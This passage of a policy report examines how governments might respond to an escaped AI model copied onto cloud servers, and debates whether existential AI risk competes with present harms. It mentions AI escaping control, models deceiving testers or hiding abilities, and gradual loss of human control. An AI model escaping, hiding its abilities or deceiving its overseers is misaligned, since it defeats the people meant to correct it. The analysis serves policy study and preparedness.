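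4. *Leadership.* The science and technology department, the Home Office and the national cybersecurity agency all have a claim to lead. Planners normally assign a lead department for each emergency on the register, but this one is not there. Ministers can settle the matter at a crisis meeting, though it costs time and the officials involved may never have rehearsed together.
5. *Containment.* Officials ask the cloud companies to shut down the servers, and the British one agrees. If it refused, ministers would have no specific power over AI with which to compel it. They could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, but only if the event threatened serious damage, for example to life or communications. That is hard to show for a copy that has not done anything yet. British regulations would not reach the servers abroad in any case.
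6. *Decision.* By Sunday, ministers must choose between working quietly with the company and warning the public and other governments. An early warning could cause panic over a harmless copy, while a late one could give a dangerous copy time to spread. No agreed threshold helps them choose.

Officials lack authority at the second, third and fifth steps, where they can only make requests. The law changes that ministers announced in October 2026 could fill some of these gaps, depending on what they contain. The fourth step needs no legislation, because the prime minister could immediately name a lead department and have it rehearse within days with the institute and the main cloud companies. Reaching the foreign servers would take agreements with other governments, which officials would need to negotiate before an incident.

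## Whether present harms and existential dangers compete for attention

Preparing for an escaped AI model takes money, staff and ministers' time. Some researchers and politicians argue that governments should spend these on harms people already suffer, and that talk of human extinction distracts from them. Others reply that both kinds of risk require much the same institutions. Researchers have tested the claim about distraction on people reading headlines, but it is harder to establish whether governments are distracted.

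### The distraction argument

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects similar views from the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, from Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, and from Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. These critics are not natural allies, since Gebru sees the extinction narrative as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies and Clegg worked for such a company.

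Critics of the focus on extinction risk start from harms such as misinformation, biased decisions and the loss of privacy, which have identifiable victims and which governments could act on now. Extinction scenarios, they argue, depend on systems that nobody has built. They also argue that these scenarios suit AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible by discussing future dangers without changing the products they sell today.

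Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none considered the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. They also argue that public attention is limited, so resources spent on one possible future must come from another or from a present problem.

Their review supports the first point much better than the second. Papers about existential risk can show what they omit, but not what other researchers or officials stopped doing as a result. The search also covered only two databases and ended in September 2024, so it missed the preprints and company reports where much AI safety research appears.

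According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but it could not rule out a catastrophe. The article also argues that both sides of the debate tend to overlook countries in the global South such as Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were a problem even before chatbots.

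### Do both risks need the same institutions?

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that concern about existential dangers distracts from present harms. Biden's 2023 executive order covered present harms as well as dangerous models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models. Funding for AI ethics organisations continued, and online searches for the subject held steady or grew. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

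This evidence shows that present harms still got attention, but they might have got more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

The case for shared institutions is strongest for legal powers. If inspectors have a right to examine a recruitment system for discrimination, Parliament could extend that right to checking whether a model deceives its testers. Incident reports and independent audits can also cover both present harms and existential dangers. Expertise is harder to share, because someone who understands employment law cannot necessarily tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

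### Three pictures of AI risk

The dispute has more than two sides. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Superintelligence pursues its own goals and wipes out humanity | Fear and regulation hold back progress | AI entrenches inequality and exploitation |
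| Hope for the future | Humanity survives and keeps control | Technology and free markets bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs | The people whom AI affects |
| Remedy | An international "off switch" for AI development | Faster development with little regulation | Community control, including the right to refuse a system |

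MIRI and DAIR disagree about which harms matter most, but both want limits on what AI companies may build. Andreessen rejects such limits. A government that shares his view can cite present harms to dismiss the risk of extinction and then do little about either.

Oldenburg and Papyshev object that in all three views, the future is more or less fixed unless people adopt that view's preferred remedy. They want governments to learn from observed results instead, by recording incidents, compensating victims and trying out policies on a small scale. They chose only one text for each view and do not explain how these ideas reach officials.

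Oldenburg and Papyshev's approach, like India's preference for gathering evidence before making binding rules, works badly if the first serious harm is irreversible. They point to American nuclear regulators, who learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island while also estimating the probability of worse ones. They acknowledge that the comparison may not hold for AI. The comparison also supports stricter controls than they propose, because a nuclear power station needs a licence before it can operate.

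### What the headline experiments found

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms, read about benefits or saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how great their impact would be.

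The table shows how the existential headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and the other two from 1 to 10.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

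If existential headlines distracted people, these figures should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment, although that experiment had no British participants.

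The headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still considered immediate harms more likely.

These results are good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop readers from worrying about bias or unemployment. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because participants could give both risks a high rating, whereas an official with money for one post has to choose. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank risks, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the separate ratings. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

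### What happens to budgets and staff

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set their agendas and allocate funding, expertise and regulatory attention. If a regulator with 100 staff sets up a team of 20 to work on loss of control, the effect on its other work depends on where those 20 come from. No other unit loses staff if the finance ministry pays for new posts. But if the regulator moves 20 people from its discrimination unit, existential dangers do take resources from present harms, as critics argue. A survey of the public would not show whether the posts were new or taken from other work.

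The British Treasury's extra money for the AI Security Institute far exceeds its yearly budget for research on AI and work. This is evidence of distraction from present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone to that research.

The institute's decision in 2025 not to focus on bias looks more like a direct trade-off, but bias lost attention partly to other present harms, since the new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse. The split between present and future harms therefore explains little of the change.

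A better test would track individual staff positions and budget lines before and after a government set up an AI safety body, and compare them with those of similar governments that did not. It would also need to cover legislative time, which is harder to expand than a budget.

### Harms that accumulate

Some philosophers and AI researchers think it is a mistake to separate present harms from existential dangers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that existing AI could affect existential risks from other sources.

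In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it with fewer ways to recover. For example, people who distrust every source of information are harder to organise in an emergency.

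*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a different outcome, one that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and people's votes and purchases matter less. People might even grow richer for a while as they lose influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, they could become unable to afford land, energy or food.

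On either account, a government that protects jobs or reliable news may also be reducing existential risk. The argument does not, however, show which harms matter most. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications but does not work out where the critical thresholds lie, so almost any ministry could claim that its work reduces existential risk.

The argument also does not cover decisive risks. If a misaligned superintelligence could escape and take over within weeks, strong unions and honest newspapers might not stop it.

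### From job loss to lost control

Kulveit and colleagues' argument can be tested as a chain of five steps.

1. *AI takes over most paid work.* The employment data so far show nothing close to this. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless think AI could also do the jobs to which displaced workers would move, because it competes with people across nearly all cognitive tasks, unlike a loom or a calculator.
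2. *The state comes to depend on AI profits.* Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, governments would have to find revenue elsewhere, and AI companies would be an obvious source. But a government could also give citizens shares in those companies, so that they still had an income to spend and tax.
3. *Politicians pay less attention to the public.* This is the most doubtful step. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Pensioners mostly do no paid work, yet few politicians ignore them. These examples are only partly reassuring, because both Norway and its pensioners still rely on other people's work. No democracy has existed in which hardly anyone's work was needed.
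4. *The people in charge hand over decisions to AI.* A government that ignores voters may still control its AI systems, in which case the problem is concentration of power. For humans to lose control, the powerful must give it up too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push them towards this, since a company that checks every decision may be slower than a rival that does not. A law could require checks from all companies in a country, but not from foreign rivals or armies.
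5. *People cannot reverse the change.* Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing mechanisms that reinforce the danger and none that slow it down. People may organise against AI long before it takes their jobs, just as customers can start a bank run merely because they expect the bank to fail.

Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate the last objection by arguing that companies that profit from replacing people would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Much then depends on whether people resist while employers still need their work. Resistance may also be dangerous. Jedlička suggests that social conflict in anticipation of advanced AI could be among the technology's most serious consequences.

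If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have a probability of about 3%. These figures are invented to illustrate how a chain of individually plausible steps can be unlikely. The calculation also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as an army handing decisions to AI while most civilians still had jobs.

The first three steps are familiar political problems, and employment policy, taxation and fair elections would be worth working on even if the last two steps never happened. In these areas, preventing present harms does not conflict with preventing existential ones, although the two can still compete for government money, which might go to either unemployment benefits or secure test environments.

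### Existential risk as national security

Governments often recast existential risk as a national security problem, for practical reasons. No ministry is responsible for humanity's survival, but security agencies already have budgets, secret intelligence and legal powers. A warning that a hostile state could use AI to shut down a power station is also easier for an official to defend than a disputed forecast of extinction, because the threat is familiar.

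National security planning can include very uncertain futures. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called the uncertainty about AI unprecedented and said the government had to be ready for "every scenario along the spectrum". In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the America First Policy Institute warns against fixating on hacking, since AI could also help people create new biological weapons.

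This approach can lead officials to act where broader warnings did not. For security reasons, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 companies access to its Mythos model instead of about 50, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The same administration seems unlikely to intervene over bias or a theory about superintelligence.

But the translation can change who or what is in danger. In July 2025 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, named two "existential threats": an Iranian nuclear weapon and "losing the A.I. arms race". *Trump's Plan to Sabotage America's AI Race*, by Climate Power, a campaign group critical of the administration, quotes his remarks. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* reports that in 2024 a US commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Burgum and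 the commission see the danger as America coming second, whereas researchers who worry about misalignment think an uncontrollable system is dangerous whichever country builds it.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that thinking of AI as a race rewards speed over caution. It adds that racing may not secure a lead, because competitors quickly copy AI knowledge. If so, a country could accept more risk and gain little.

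The focus on enemies can also divert attention from a government's own mistakes. In September, Marcus (2026), in *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI*, quoted a journalist's report that an AI-assisted intelligence document had led the American military to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The AI had made up the claim about the parts, and the error reportedly "almost started a war". Chatbots invent facts every day, and here that ordinary failure could have had catastrophic consequences. In June the administration had told security agencies to adopt AI faster, although with some new safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

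### Two opposite criticisms of Washington

Critics accuse the Trump administration both of favouring distant dangers and of neglecting them. Bareis and colleagues make the first criticism, arguing that Trump's alliance with Elon Musk, and the ties between Vice President JD Vance, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking.

This is unconvincing. Oldenburg and Papyshev use Andreessen as their main example of someone who opposes fears of existential danger from AI. In September 2026 Trump described human extinction through AI as one of the "things that won't happen" (Mills 2026, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*), and he called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Some supporters go further, such as Doescher (2026), who argues in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful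 enough* that the danger is too little progress.

The criticism is stronger if the distant danger is a future in which China leads. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the Trump administration treats American technological primacy as a matter of national security, which lets it oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. The same reasoning can be used against rules on present harms, since these may also slow companies down.

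The opposite criticism has more direct support. The White House wants existing regulators to oversee AI in their own industries. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, accepts that this may work for familiar uses but points out that no such regulator covers AI help with bioweapons, autonomous cyberattacks or uncontrollable models. Kelly and Martin argue in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* that even a modest chance of an existential catastrophe justifies precautions now, and that the 2025 plan increases the danger.

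Fortune (2026) described the administration's renewed interest in testing models as concerned less with ethics or existential danger than with immediate threats to national security. This suggests that both criticisms divide the risks in the wrong way. The administration has responded most firmly where it can identify an attacker. Job losses are a present harm and misaligned models are mostly a future one, but both can occur without an attacker.
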